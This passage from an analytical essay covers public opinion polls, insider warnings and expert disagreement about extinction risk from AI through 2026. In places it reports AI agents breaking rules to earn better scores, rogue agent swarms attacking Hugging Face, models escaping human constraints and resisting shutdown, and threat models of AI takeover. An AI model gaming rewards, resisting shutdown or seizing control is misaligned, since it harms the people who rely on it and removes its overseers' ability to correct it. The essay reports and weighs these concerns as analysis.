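Sceptics can fairly use this ranking to show that the public isn't preoccupied with killer machines. It is less useful for judging the danger, since the public may rank the other causes badly. Many people in both YouGov lists were worried about asteroids, but 80,000 Hours, a careers charity that encourages people to work on risks from AI, points out in *The public is more concerned about AI causing extinction than we thought* that collisions big enough to cause a mass extinction are exceedingly rare. The charity also thinks climate change is very unlikely to kill everyone. People may find it easier to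 imagine disasters that have happened before, or that they have heard about since school.

### What people say without a list

From July 31 to August 2, 2024, Elsey and Moss asked 1,452 British adults to write down the three things they thought most likely to cause human extinction in the next 100 years (*British public perception of existential risks*, 2024). They did not offer a list of options, to avoid suggesting answers. After weighting the answers to match the population, they estimated that 9% of British adults would mention AI. Climate change came first with 58%, followed by nuclear and other weapons of mass destruction with 42%, pandemics with 37% and cosmic events such as asteroids with 25%.

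In 2023, YouGov gave British respondents a list of causes, and 17% chose robots or AI. That was a larger share than wrote down AI without a list, even though most of YouGov's respondents seem to have chosen two causes, while most people who wrote their own answers gave three. For climate change, the share was smaller with the list, at 38% compared with 58% without one, partly because YouGov's respondents chose fewer causes.

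Elsey and Moss offer two possible explanations. People may not think of AI until someone mentions it, and then find the idea plausible. Or they may think of it and leave it out because it sounds silly.

An earlier American survey slightly supports the second explanation. In April 2023, Rethink Priorities asked people to guess what percentage of their fellow citizens thought AI was at least moderately likely to cause human extinction within ten years. The average guess was 18%, twice the 9% who said they thought so themselves. People who are embarrassed by their own opinion may attribute it to others, but people may also just be bad at guessing what others think. Rethink Priorities could not tell which was true.

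### Believing it without putting it first

In *The Argument*'s poll of June 2026, 27% of voters thought extinction from AI was likely, but only 6% listed AI among their two most important issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction was likely but did not list AI.

If 27% of voters thought extinction likely and 25% thought so without ranking AI in their top two issues, only about 2% both expected extinction and ranked AI that high. That is roughly 7% of the people who expected extinction. The other 4% of voters who put AI in their top two came from the 73% who didn't expect extinction, and make up about 5% of that group. Rounding makes these shares imprecise, but expecting extinction seems to have made people hardly any more likely to treat AI as a leading issue.

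If 27% of voters sincerely believed that AI would probably kill their children, we would expect more of them to care how politicians dealt with it. Perhaps they expected extinction in the distant future, or formed an opinion only when the pollster asked. Jain, who directs political data at *The Argument*, thinks the danger stays theoretical for people until they see its effects in their own lives.

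People may also ignore a danger because they feel helpless. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) quotes Ron Theusch, a 58-year-old truck driver in Minnesota, who brought up *The Terminator*, in which robots "came back and killed everybody", and added, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it". His main concern was that self-driving trucks would take his job. Rethink Priorities suggested something similar in 2023, after finding that daily worry about AI was more closely linked to expecting net harm from it than to expecting extinction. People can plan for losing a job, so they may spend more time thinking about it.

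AI could quickly become more important to voters. Jain compares it with abortion in the United States. Polls had shown that ending the constitutional right to abortion would be unpopular, but not how much it would hurt the Republicans, and opinion collapsed once the Supreme Court ended it. *The Argument*'s poll predates the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, so it doesn't show how voters ranked AI after that summer's news.

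Few people oppose safety measures, even though few treat AI as a top issue. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 86% wanted to require AI companies to meet independent safety standards, even if that slowed development. Thirty per cent thought companies should stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and another 47% wanted them to slow down. In the *Politico* poll, 48% preferred to pause and 31% to carry on.

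In June 2023, Rethink Priorities estimated that 59% of American adults agreed and 26% disagreed with the one-sentence statement on extinction that researchers and executives had signed the month before. It warned that people who agree with a general statement may not support the specific policies needed to act on it.

### Dangerous people or dangerous machines

Quinnipiac also asked which worried people more, humans using AI to harm humanity or autonomous AI agents doing so. Fifty-two per cent chose humans and 33% chose agents. Another 2% volunteered that neither would harm humanity, and 12% gave no opinion.

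Some of the 73% in Quinnipiac's poll who are concerned about human survival may be thinking only of misuse, and may find the idea of machines seeking power for themselves absurd. No more than a third of Americans say that autonomous agents worry them more than misuse does.

People could choose only one answer, though, so the 52% may include many who also worry about autonomous agents. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (September 18, 2026) reports that most Americans worry about AI models acting on their own to harm people.

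### Younger people and people who use AI

In April 2023, 63% of people who used AI tools somewhat or very often were at least somewhat concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 37% of those who never used them. The two groups were almost equally concerned about nuclear weapons (70% and 69%), so the AI users weren't simply more anxious about everything.

Age probably explains part of the difference. Younger people were probably more likely to have tried ChatGPT in its first months, and 60% of adults under 30 were concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 30% of those aged 65 and over. Younger adults were also about twice as likely to be concerned about the human race ending from any cause. AI users may also have been more likely to have an opinion. They supported a pause in AI development at least as often as other Americans, opposed it more often, and were much less likely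 to be unsure.

Americans who use AI regularly are more often optimistic than pessimistic about its effect on society. In June 2025, 51% of those who used it at least weekly expected a positive effect and 27% expected a negative one, according to YouGov (2025). Working in technology seems to make little difference to people's concern about extinction. When YouGov asked 2,177 American citizens in early 2026 whether they were concerned that any technology would end the human race, 43% of those who had ever worked in the technology industry said they were, compared with 41% of Americans overall.

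### How opinion has changed

The best way to follow opinion over time is to compare answers to the same question. On YouGov's original question, 46% of respondents were concerned in April 2023, 37% in March 2025 and 43% in June 2025. The public was less worried in early 2025 than two years earlier, although AI had become much more capable. The 2023 polls followed soon after GPT-4's release and the open letter calling for a pause, when AI was constantly in the news, so the answers may depend more on recent headlines than on what AI can do.

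YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that concern among American liberals rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% by September 2026. Concern among conservatives barely changed over the same period, going from 45% to 44%.

Other polls that month also found a partisan gap. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) describes a survey of 2,140 adults by AP-NORC, a partnership between the Associated Press and a research institute at the University of Chicago. In YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), Democrats were much more likely than Republicans to call the risks of AI very serious. The table compares these answers with older ones.

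| When | Answer | Left-leaning group | Right-leaning group |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | AI is the likeliest cause of extinction | Democrats 3% | Republicans 6% |
| 2023 | Concerned about AI ending humanity | Liberals 42% | Conservatives 45% |
| August 2025 | AI is among the three likeliest causes | Democrats 12% | Republicans 18% |
| February–March 2026 | Concerned that any technology will end humanity | Democrats 46% | Republicans 37% |
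| September 2026 | Concerned about AI ending humanity | Liberals 61% | Conservatives 44% |
| September 2026 | At least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity | Harris voters 70% | Trump voters 60% |
| September 2026 | The risks of AI are very serious | Democrats 53% | Republicans 29% |
| September 2026 | AI is developing too fast | Democrats 76% | Republicans 54% |

The two polls in which Republicans seem more worried both made people choose from a list of causes. In August 2025, 56% of Democrats chose climate change but only 12% of Republicans did, so Republicans had more choices left for other dangers. Elsey and Moss suspected the same effect in Britain, where voters for the right-wing party Reform UK were the most likely to mention AI and among the less likely to mention climate change. The early Republican lead may therefore have had little to do with AI. YouGov's question about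 concern doesn't have this problem, and it found liberals and conservatives almost equally concerned in 2023.

The later split may have arisen because people take cues from politicians they support. President Trump has dismissed warnings about extinction and made AI development a priority, so a Democrat may now see worrying about AI as part of opposing him. The polls don't test this explanation. Liberals may instead have been reacting to AI companies' growing power, or conservatives may have followed different news.

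The partisan split is also much smaller than on many political issues. Most Trump voters saw at least a moderate risk, and they were as likely as Harris voters to call it "almost certain" that AI could destroy humanity. In the AP-NORC survey, similar shares of both parties wanted the government to prioritize keeping AI under human control.

The September polls followed a burst of warnings from inside the AI companies, but most of them asked about extinction in a new form, so there are no August figures to show whether the warnings contributed to the high results. The Existential Risk Observatory has asked Americans the same open question since December 2022, which is to list three events that could cause human extinction within 100 years. The share who mentioned AI rose from 7% in the first survey to 12% in April 2023, 15% in April 2024, 24% in December 2025 and 34% in the latest, in 2026.

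With only 300 respondents, the latest figure could be off by about five points by chance, but the rise from 7% to 34% is far too large to be chance alone. The Observatory's author thinks faster progress in AI and the summer's incidents with rogue agents may have contributed. The author doesn't consider the 34% very meaningful in itself, partly because some participants clearly didn't take the questions seriously. The respondents also came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take surveys, and may follow AI news more closely than most Americans do.

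Even if concern about extinction rose sharply in 2026, people's expectations of AI's everyday effects barely changed. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, almost the same as in March.

### Other countries, and the gap between experts and the public

Most of these polls are American, but concern elsewhere also appears fairly common without being dominant. In an earlier round of the Existential Risk Observatory's open question, 11% of Dutch respondents mentioned AI, compared with 7% of Americans. The British figure was 9% in 2024. In September 2026, YouGov published *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI*, so American party politics is unlikely to be the only reason for the rise in concern.

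O'Donovan and colleagues made a rough comparison between their survey of AI researchers and a 2023 survey of the public by the UK's Office for National Statistics. Twenty-eight per cent of the public thought AI's risks outweighed its benefits, compared with 9% of researchers. More than a third of the public, but fewer than 1% of researchers, didn't believe AI could improve people's lives at all.

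The public and the researchers agreed much more about harms. From a list of possible negative effects, both groups most often chose disinformation, the use of people's data without consent, and cybercrime. The public's fourth choice was worse customer service. The comparison isn't exact because the researchers came from 92 countries, but those based in Britain gave similar answers to the rest.

In 2025 the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, compared the public's views with those of 1,013 people it classed as AI experts. According to O'Donovan and colleagues, the experts were more optimistic, but both groups wanted more regulation. The questions they mention covered AI's effects on parts of society and how to govern it, but not human extinction. An expert who expects AI to improve medicine and education may still think it has a 5% chance of killing everyone, so Pew's results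 can't show that experts consider the public's fear of extinction a scare story.

Two surveys from 2023 allow the closest comparison between the public and researchers. In Rethink Priorities' poll, the public's median estimate for extinction by 2100 was 15%. Researchers in the AI Impacts survey gave a median of 5% for extinction or permanent disempowerment within 100 years, so the public's figure was three times as high for a narrower outcome. But members of the public in Karger's "1 in X" experiment began with a median of 2%, below the researchers' figure. Whether the public appears more worried than the experts therefore depends on whom pollsters ask and how.

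## Warnings from company insiders and the response of governments

Unlike most people who answer opinion polls, employees of AI companies have worked on advanced AI systems, and some use models months before the public can. The value of a warning from one of them depends on what that employee could know and on what they gain or lose by speaking.

### The statements of 2023 and 2025

On May 30, 2023, the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority alongside other societal ...". Hinton and Bengio signed it, as did Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. The statement contains no probability or date, so someone who put the risk at 0.5% and someone who put it at 50% could both have signed.

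LeCun and Ng did not sign the statement. LeCun wrote that superhuman AI was nowhere near the top of the list of existential risks, largely because it didn't exist yet, and that discussing its safety was premature until someone could design a machine as clever as a dog. Ng was more worried about pandemics, climate change and asteroids. He expected AI to help with all of them, so he wanted it to advance faster. Narayanan replied to the statement with the philosopher Seth Lazar and the AI researcher Jeremy Howard. They thought most signatories believed runaway AI was some way off, so more urgent harms should come first. That was a fair reading of the signatories' views in 2023, but several people who gave warnings in 2026 were talking about the next few years.

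In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a much more demanding statement, which called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and strong public support. Hinton and Bengio signed again, joined by Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, Prince Harry and Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon. Extinction appears only in the preamble, at the end of a list of concerns that begins with people becoming economically obsolete.

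Altman, Hassabis and Amodei had all signed in 2023, but none of them signed this time. A person can think a danger deserves priority without wanting a ban, and this ban would have stopped work central to their companies' plans. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, dismissed the statement as nice to sign but impossible for any government to turn into policy. The statement did leave out how anyone would decide that scientists had reached a consensus.

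### September 2026

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that AI might soon automate AI research and advance "beyond our ability to understand or control" it. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing down. The signatories included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and an Anthropic co-founder, Jared Kaplan. Their statement is about control and does not mention extinction.

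When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on September 8, he wrote on X that AI's own developers sincerely think it "could kill us all by the end of the decade", according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a language model, and said neither company was acting responsibly. His post had more than 150 million views within two days.

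Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (giving AI the aims its developers intend), replied that Coxon was right. He put the chance that AI would kill all humans within the next decade at more than 10%, and added that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to have one. Hubinger meant literal extinction, though according to Outlook India's *AI Could ‘Kill All Humans’?*, he called the risk from existing models "low". Samuel Marks, another research leader at Anthropic, said that "human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)" could come in the next few years.

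Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher who used to work at OpenAI, spoke next. He announced that he was joining the board of OpenAI's nonprofit and said there was a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". His warning was about losing control, after which he thought "most people could die", although the headline of Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026) presents it as support for an extinction warning. Hinton did mean extinction when he told the BBC that a 10% risk was "not unreasonable".

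In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on September 12, 2026, Amodei called for slower progress and gave two reasons for having changed his mind. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its successors. The second was the attack on Hugging Face, which convinced him that a swarm of agents that was more capable but no better aligned could do catastrophic damage. He feared that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm might be able to take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers, causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Both reasons concern losing control of AI, and the disaster he describes is economic.

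Amodei thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about alignment. He compares it to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Now he thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. He proposes three steps:

- Each leading company gives outside evaluators the kind of access its own employees have.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress.
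- Democratic governments try to reach agreement with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed to the first step on its own. Altman said OpenAI would match it, Elon Musk posted "Dario is right", and Hassabis said "the direction is correct", according to the SmarterArticles blog post *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026). None of those three replies mentions extinction. Anthropic acted on its promise in October by giving six METR staff employee-like access, according to its *An update on independent evaluators*. OpenAI followed in November, when its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four outside assessors.

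### What Coxon could and couldn't know

Coxon's post claims that people at the companies privately believe AI could kill everyone, and that they are right. He is a good witness to what they believe, since he worked alongside them, and Hubinger and Marks confirmed it within hours. But he offered almost nothing outsiders could check to show that the belief is correct.

Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, complains that Coxon produced no documents, named no dangerous project and proposed no law. The journalist Ian Krietzberg similarly argued that Coxon wasn't blowing the whistle, because he revealed nothing about either company that wasn't already public. Coxon told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety to stay ahead of its rivals. He worried that competition would force it to cut corners later. His post is therefore an informed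 opinion about incentives, which an economist outside the company could also assess.

That opinion did cost Coxon money. He left Anthropic after four months, and employees must stay for six before they own any of their shares, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). He still has shares in OpenAI, so he still has a financial tie to the industry. Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) states in its headline that he spent three years at Anthropic, which exaggerates his inside knowledge of the company.

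Giving up a fortune is strong evidence that someone is sincere, but not that they are correct. Some of William Miller's followers reportedly left their crops in the fields in 1844 because they expected the world to end before winter.

The people who stayed raise the opposite doubt. If Hubinger thinks his industry has a one in ten chance of killing everybody, why does he still work in it? Cal Newport, a computer scientist, put the complaint in a headline, *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*. Amodei answers that if careful companies stopped, they would leave AI to authoritarian governments. An employee who accepts this can believe in the danger and still go to work, particularly if their job is to reduce it. But someone could use the same argument to keep a well-paid job whatever the risk was, so staying tells us little about what they believe.

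### Worried people in worried companies

Anthropic has attracted people who were already worried about AI, which makes it hard to tell how much of their worry comes from what they learned there. Suppose 2,000 of 10,000 AI researchers worry about extinction. If 8% of the worried ones join a company known for safety, and only 2% of the others do, it will employ 160 of each. Half of its researchers will be worried, compared with a fifth of the field, even if none of them has seen anything alarming at work.

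Marks says that more senior employees at AI companies tend to be more concerned. They may know more, but at Anthropic the most senior people include the founders, who left OpenAI partly because of concerns about safety. Leaders of companies with a different history have been much calmer. In June 2023 Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, told *Wired* that he was "not at all worried" about AGI arriving, or arriving fast. But Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, had signed the statement on extinction a few weeks earlier.

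The people giving the warnings also know one another. Christiano and Amodei wrote an influential paper on AI safety together in 2016, and Coxon, Hubinger and Marks were colleagues. If they share a mistaken assumption, their five warnings may be little better as evidence than one.

Someone who changed their mind after seeing new evidence would be more persuasive than someone who was already worried. Christiano was already worried in 2023, and has mainly changed his view of how soon the danger will come. Semafor describes him as a longstanding believer that AI would develop fairly gradually and that people would make it safe. But in his April 2023 post *My views on "doom"*, he gave a 46% chance that humanity would irreversibly ruin its future within ten years of building powerful AI. A week later, Fortune (2023) reported his view that disaster would most likely come after society had grown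 dependent on AI, not "out of the blue".

Christiano's reasons are also unusually easy to test without trusting him. He points to OpenAI's forecast that AI might be able to do all of the company's AI research within 18 months, and to published reports of agents breaking rules to earn a better score. He thinks that if AI could fully automate the research, six months might bring more progress in algorithms than the past decade. He has no shares in OpenAI, though the company benefits from having him. The OpenAI Foundation introduced him as "an independent voice" on whether the industry's safeguards are good enough.

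### Would slowing down cost Amodei anything?

A warning is more believable when acting on it would hurt the person who gives it. Amodei's essay asks governments to restrict his own industry, but the restrictions might not hurt his company. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was ahead of its competitors when Amodei, its chief executive, proposed a slowdown. The company was also preparing to sell shares to the public. Limiting how fast every company develops AI could protect the leader, and Amodei writes that a coordinated slowdown would not mean "sacrificing commercial advantage".

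Karpf is willing to assume that Amodei is sincere. But he objects to letting the industry supervise itself, which would be a reasonable objection even if the risk of extinction were 50%. Anthropic's record on outside scrutiny is mixed. According to Gaydio, a British radio station, the *Financial Times* reported in the same week as Hubinger's post that the company had declined to give its latest model to Britain's AI Security Institute for testing before release.

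Marketing through fear is a weaker explanation for July's statement, because 1,171 people at competing companies signed it. The signers still have shares and salaries that depend on the industry's importance, but it would be odd for so many rivals to join in one advertising campaign.

### Knowing the machine and knowing the future

Insiders' biggest advantage over outsiders is knowing what unreleased models can do and how quickly they are improving. An outside check now supports Amodei's claim that progress had sped up. METR, which had access to Anthropic's internal data, estimated in November that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025 (*Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*).

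The insiders' advantage shrinks with each later step in the argument. Predicting that fast progress will lead to human extinction requires judging whether governments would intervene, whether defenders would keep up, and whether an AI in control would have any reason to spare people. Training language models teaches people little about these questions. In the PBS News Hour's *AI researcher says companies are ignoring catastrophic risks* (2026), Amrith Ramkumar, a reporter who had interviewed Coxon, said the worried researchers expect models to improve themselves, learn to reject human commands, and perhaps take control of drones or robots. Ramkumar stressed that they considered the later events very hard to predict. Coxon could be right about the first stage without being able to judge the last any better than a well-read outsider.

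Their shorter-term predictions are more useful for judging them. Coxon told the BBC that disaster might be two years away in the worst case, and as little as six months to a year away in one scenario involving swarms of agents. If no such disaster has happened by September 2028, people should trust his timing less, although he did call it a worst case. Amodei's window of 6 to 12 months ends in September 2027. By then, evaluators should be able to test in a sealed environment whether agents could build the network he fears.

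Insiders' warnings should still raise an outsider's estimate of the danger, although they cannot support a figure as exact as 10%. Fortune (2026) counts at least four similar warnings since 2023 from people more senior than Coxon, and companies have since reported behaviour that earlier warnings described. The testimony is good evidence that many well-informed people are frightened and that AI research is accelerating.

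### Why nobody should average the numbers

The table gives some well-known personal estimates. Amodei's comes from an *Axios* event in September 2025, where he said there was a 25% chance that things would go "really, really badly".

| Person | Date | Estimate | Outcome | Period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ord | 2020 | about 10% | Existential catastrophe from misaligned AI | Next century |
| Christiano | April 2023 | 46% | Humanity irreversibly ruins its future | Within 10 years of powerful AI |
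| LeCun | 2024 | below 0.01% | AI wipes out humanity | None given |
| Amodei | September 2025 | 25% | Things go "really, really badly" | None given |
| Hubinger | September 2026 | above 10% | AI kills all humans | Next decade |
| Hinton | September 2026 | 10% "not unreasonable" | AI wipes out humanity | Next decade |
| Christiano | September 2026 | 4%, then 15% | Catastrophic, irreversible loss of control | Next year, then next three years |

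The latest figures from Hubinger, Christiano and Amodei are estimates of different things, so their average, about 17%, is not the probability of any of them. One figure is for everyone dying within ten years, another is for losing control within three, and the third has neither a deadline nor a clear outcome.

The risk of extinction from a takeover depends on how likely a takeover is to kill everyone. Greenblatt's rough guess is 25%. Combined with Christiano's 15% chance of a takeover in the next three years, that gives an extinction risk of about 4%. If most takeovers would end in extinction, as the sceptical reader believes, the risk would be close to 15%. Christiano's estimates of takeover risk, 4% in the first year and 15% over three, also imply that the danger is growing, because the second and third years must average nearly 6%.

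Even if everyone had answered the same question, the average would depend on who was in the table. These people were included because they are famous or their estimates made news. Leaving out LeCun would raise the average, and adding ten superforecasters would lower it, even with no new evidence about AI. Christiano said his own figures express how big he thinks the problem is, and that he has no model that produces precise or stable estimates.

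### Trump's answer

President Trump seemed open to restrictions on AI earlier in 2026. Asked in April whether AI needed safeguards or a "kill switch", he replied that "there should be", according to the Future of Life Institute's *FLI's President and CEO on Trump's support for an AI 'kill switch'* (2026). In July, after the attack on Hugging Face, he said "We're looking at controls" but added that he did not want to fall behind China (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Reveals If He's Looking at AI Controls*). Both remarks were about controlling AI rather than about extinction.

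When reporters asked Trump about extinction on September 10, he said he had no concerns about it and was worried about losing to China, which he thought was about a year behind, according to *Trump waves off AI extinction fears, EU wants global rules* (Constantin, 2026). Four days later he called the warnings part of a "sick conspiracy". He wrote that a strong and smart president was the only guardrail AI needed, and told a technology conference that "the robots will not be taking over" (Basu, 2026, *I am the Hoax Buster*). At the end of the month he cut short a press session when a reporter began to challenge the word "hoax", according to *Trump Handlers Cut Event* (Wilkins, 2026).

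Trump's point about China is about what to do, not how large the risk is. It also assumes that whoever builds the most powerful AI will control it. If Christiano is right that people would permanently lose control of a superintelligence built with today's methods, building one first would not help.

His officials have been more cautious in private. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported in July that some of them thought a completely hands-off approach to AI was untenable. Fears about hacking had already led the administration to improvise regulation twice that summer, over models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

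Later in September, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to set up a channel for discussing AI safety. The White House said they had also agreed to call the technology "super intelligence" (CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). When they met again in Shenzhen on November 19, Trump opposed global regulation, while Xi wanted AI to remain under human control (EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). Trump did say that the two countries needed some "joint guardrails", but gave no details (Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front*, December 2026), and he has not withdrawn his dismissal of the extinction risk.

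### Legislators and other governments

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a plan to ban superintelligence on September 3, five days before Coxon resigned, so his post cannot have prompted it. They unveiled the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on September 23, with penalties modelled on those for illegal work on nuclear weapons, according to SmarterArticles. The bill, which has not become law, would also pause advanced AI development and outlaw systems with certain "precursor" traits. These provisions depend on what a system can do, not on how likely it is to kill anyone, so a legislator could support them whether they feared extinction or only a loss of control. The magazine *Reason* objected in November that the definition of a precursor was broad enough to criminalise AI systems already in use.

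In Britain, the former minister Darren Jones cited Hubinger's estimate when he called for a new multinational treaty on AI. His is one of the few official appeals to rest openly on a figure for extinction. Later that month, during the United Nations meetings in New York, a group of heads of state issued *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*. The Future of Life Institute welcomed world leaders' calls at the UN for pacing and coordination, but thought the situation was urgent enough to need practical measures.

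The Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, went further in November. Its essay *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* warned that advanced models already showed signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. According to the LessWrong post *Trump on superintelligence*, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. Xi's own remarks in Shenzhen were about human control.

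If China is a year behind, as Trump says, it would benefit from an agreement that made American companies slow down, so *Qiushi*'s warning deserves some of the same suspicion as Amodei's.

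## Why informed people disagree, and what changes their minds

Evan Hubinger and Yann LeCun both work in AI and can read the same incident reports, but Hubinger's estimate of the risk of extinction is more than a thousand times LeCun's. *Why They Disagree*, a working paper from the business school INSEAD about debates on the Lex Fridman podcast, sorts such differences into disagreements over definitions, facts, causes and morals. Definitions and morals explain some of the spread in p(doom) figures, because people mean different things by doom and don't all think living under machines would be terrible. They can't explain much of the gap between Hubinger and LeCun, who were both talking about AI killing everyone.

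A popular explanation for the disagreement is that sceptics haven't read the arguments. Other people say the two sides expect AGI at different times, disagree about what AI can do, or start from different assumptions about how the world usually changes.

### Tools and agents

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 AI experts to find out how much they knew about the case for worrying. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, and about 10% replied. Two thirds of the respondents were academics, about a sixth worked in industry, and about ten were AI safety researchers.

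The experts rated their agreement with nine statements, and their answers tended to form two clusters. In the first, which Field calls "AI as controllable tool", experts who thought future AIs would be "tools without their own goals or drives" also tended to think that we could always turn off an AI that behaved badly and that talk of catastrophe was overstated. In the second, "AI as uncontrollable agent", experts expected advanced AI to develop drives for self-preservation and control, and thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

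Field also asked experts for the top misconception about catastrophic risk. One answered, "AIs can be turned off if they behave badly". Another named the belief that AI would eventually destroy humans.

Few people fit either cluster perfectly. Seventy-seven per cent of the sample agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated, so at least a fifth agreed with both.

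### Does knowing the arguments make people worry?

Many of the experts didn't know basic AI safety terms. Sixty-three per cent had never heard of instrumental convergence or had only heard the name. The figure was 58% for scalable oversight, which means ways of supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors, and 33% for the alignment problem. Field writes in the abstract that only 21% "had heard of" instrumental convergence, but the detailed results show that 21% knew it well or fairly well.

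Experts who knew terms such as "scalable oversight" were less likely to see AI as a controllable tool. Among those familiar with that term, 15% thought we could always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the rest. Field suggests that some scepticism may come more from not knowing the research than from disagreeing with it.

The sample is too small to support strong conclusions. Roughly 25 people knew scalable oversight well, so the 15% of them who trusted the off switch were about four people. The ten or so safety researchers were probably in that group, and most of them came from the Cambridge fellowship where Field did the study. If all ten were in it and none trusted the off switch, then four of the other 15 did, which is 27% and much closer to 41%. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and rejecting the claim that risks are overstated was also weak,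 at 0.23, which means familiarity statistically accounted for about 5% of the variation in answers.

Even a strong correlation wouldn't show that knowledge causes concern. People who already worry about AI have more reason to read about it, and some make it their job. Similarly, people who know what a rising sign is are probably more likely to believe in astrology, but that doesn't mean sceptics would believe in it if they learned the terms. A sceptic of AI risk could also reverse Field's argument, because the most worried experts knew slightly less about ordinary machine learning.

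People can also know the idea of instrumental convergence without knowing the term. Just over half the sample expected advanced AI to develop drives for self-preservation, which is a large part of what the thesis predicts.

Field included a better test of cause and effect. Each expert was randomly assigned one of four passages to read: Stuart Russell on alignment, Bill Joy's essay on the dangers of new technologies, a vivid scenario by Leopold Aschenbrenner, or a *WIRED* article that didn't mention AGI or existential risk. If sceptics were unworried only because they hadn't encountered the arguments, the first three passages should have worried them more than the *WIRED* article. Opinions shifted slightly towards concern, but not by enough to rule out chance. Only 87 people reached this part of the survey, about 22 per passage, so the test could easily have missed a moderate effect. Reading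 for a few minutes is also a weak substitute for studying a subject.

### Eight weeks of argument

The Forecasting Research Institute gave its participants far more time. After the 2022 tournament, critics complained that the superforecasters hadn't properly absorbed the case for AI risk. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes a follow-up project in April and May 2023 that brought together 11 sceptics and 11 worried participants.

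Nine of the 11 sceptics were superforecasters, and all 11 had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament. The worried group consisted of AI safety researchers and others who knew the subject well. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, suggested many of them. The typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the typical worried participant spent 31. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other side, and each had to summarise the other's view.

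They were estimating the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. For this project, that meant extinction or a collapse so severe that for a million years there would be fewer than a million people or almost no economy. The definition excluded a future in which billions of people lived comfortably under the control of machines.

The median sceptic's estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the median worried participant's fell from 25% to 20%. Six of the worried group lowered their estimates and none raised them, but little of this change was due to the sceptics. Three of the six said they had changed their minds because governments and the public had begun to take the danger seriously after GPT-4 came out. One moved some probability to an AI takeover that people would survive, which the definition didn't cover. Another had learned more about how often other species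 died out after humans appeared.

Rosenberg and colleagues asked both the sceptics and the worried group for the best arguments on each side, and each group's summary of the other's case closely matched the other's own. Misunderstanding therefore doesn't seem to have been the main reason they disagreed. This is good evidence that informed sceptics have heard the arguments for worrying, but it doesn't show that the average machine learning researcher, who hasn't spent 80 hours on the subject, has heard them too.

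### What would change their minds

Rosenberg and colleagues also looked for questions about the near future whose answers would bring the groups closer together. From about 250 ideas, they chose a few dozen, nearly all of which would have an answer by 2030. Participants estimated how likely each event was, and how likely catastrophe would be if the event happened. The table shows the median answers for some of these events. Without any of these events, the median estimates of catastrophe were about 0.1% for the sceptics and 20 to 25% for the worried group.

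| Event by 2030 | Chance: sceptics | Chance: worried | Risk if it happens: sceptics | Risk if it happens: worried |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR or a similar group finds that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown | 1% | 25% | 1% | 25% |
| The median superforecaster puts extinction from AI at 5% or more | 5% | 30% | 1% | 28% |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their risk estimates | 3% | 20% | 0.1% | 6% |
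| Experts chosen by the worried group agree that alignment has a solution in theory | 5% | 5% | 0.1% | 2% |
| Two major powers are officially at war for at least a year | 2% | 11.5% | 0.2% | 40% |
| A developer tries to disable an expensive AI that has sought power | 5% | 30% | 0.2% | 30% |
| AI solves one of a set of famous mathematical problems | 20% | 10% | 0.12% | 20% |

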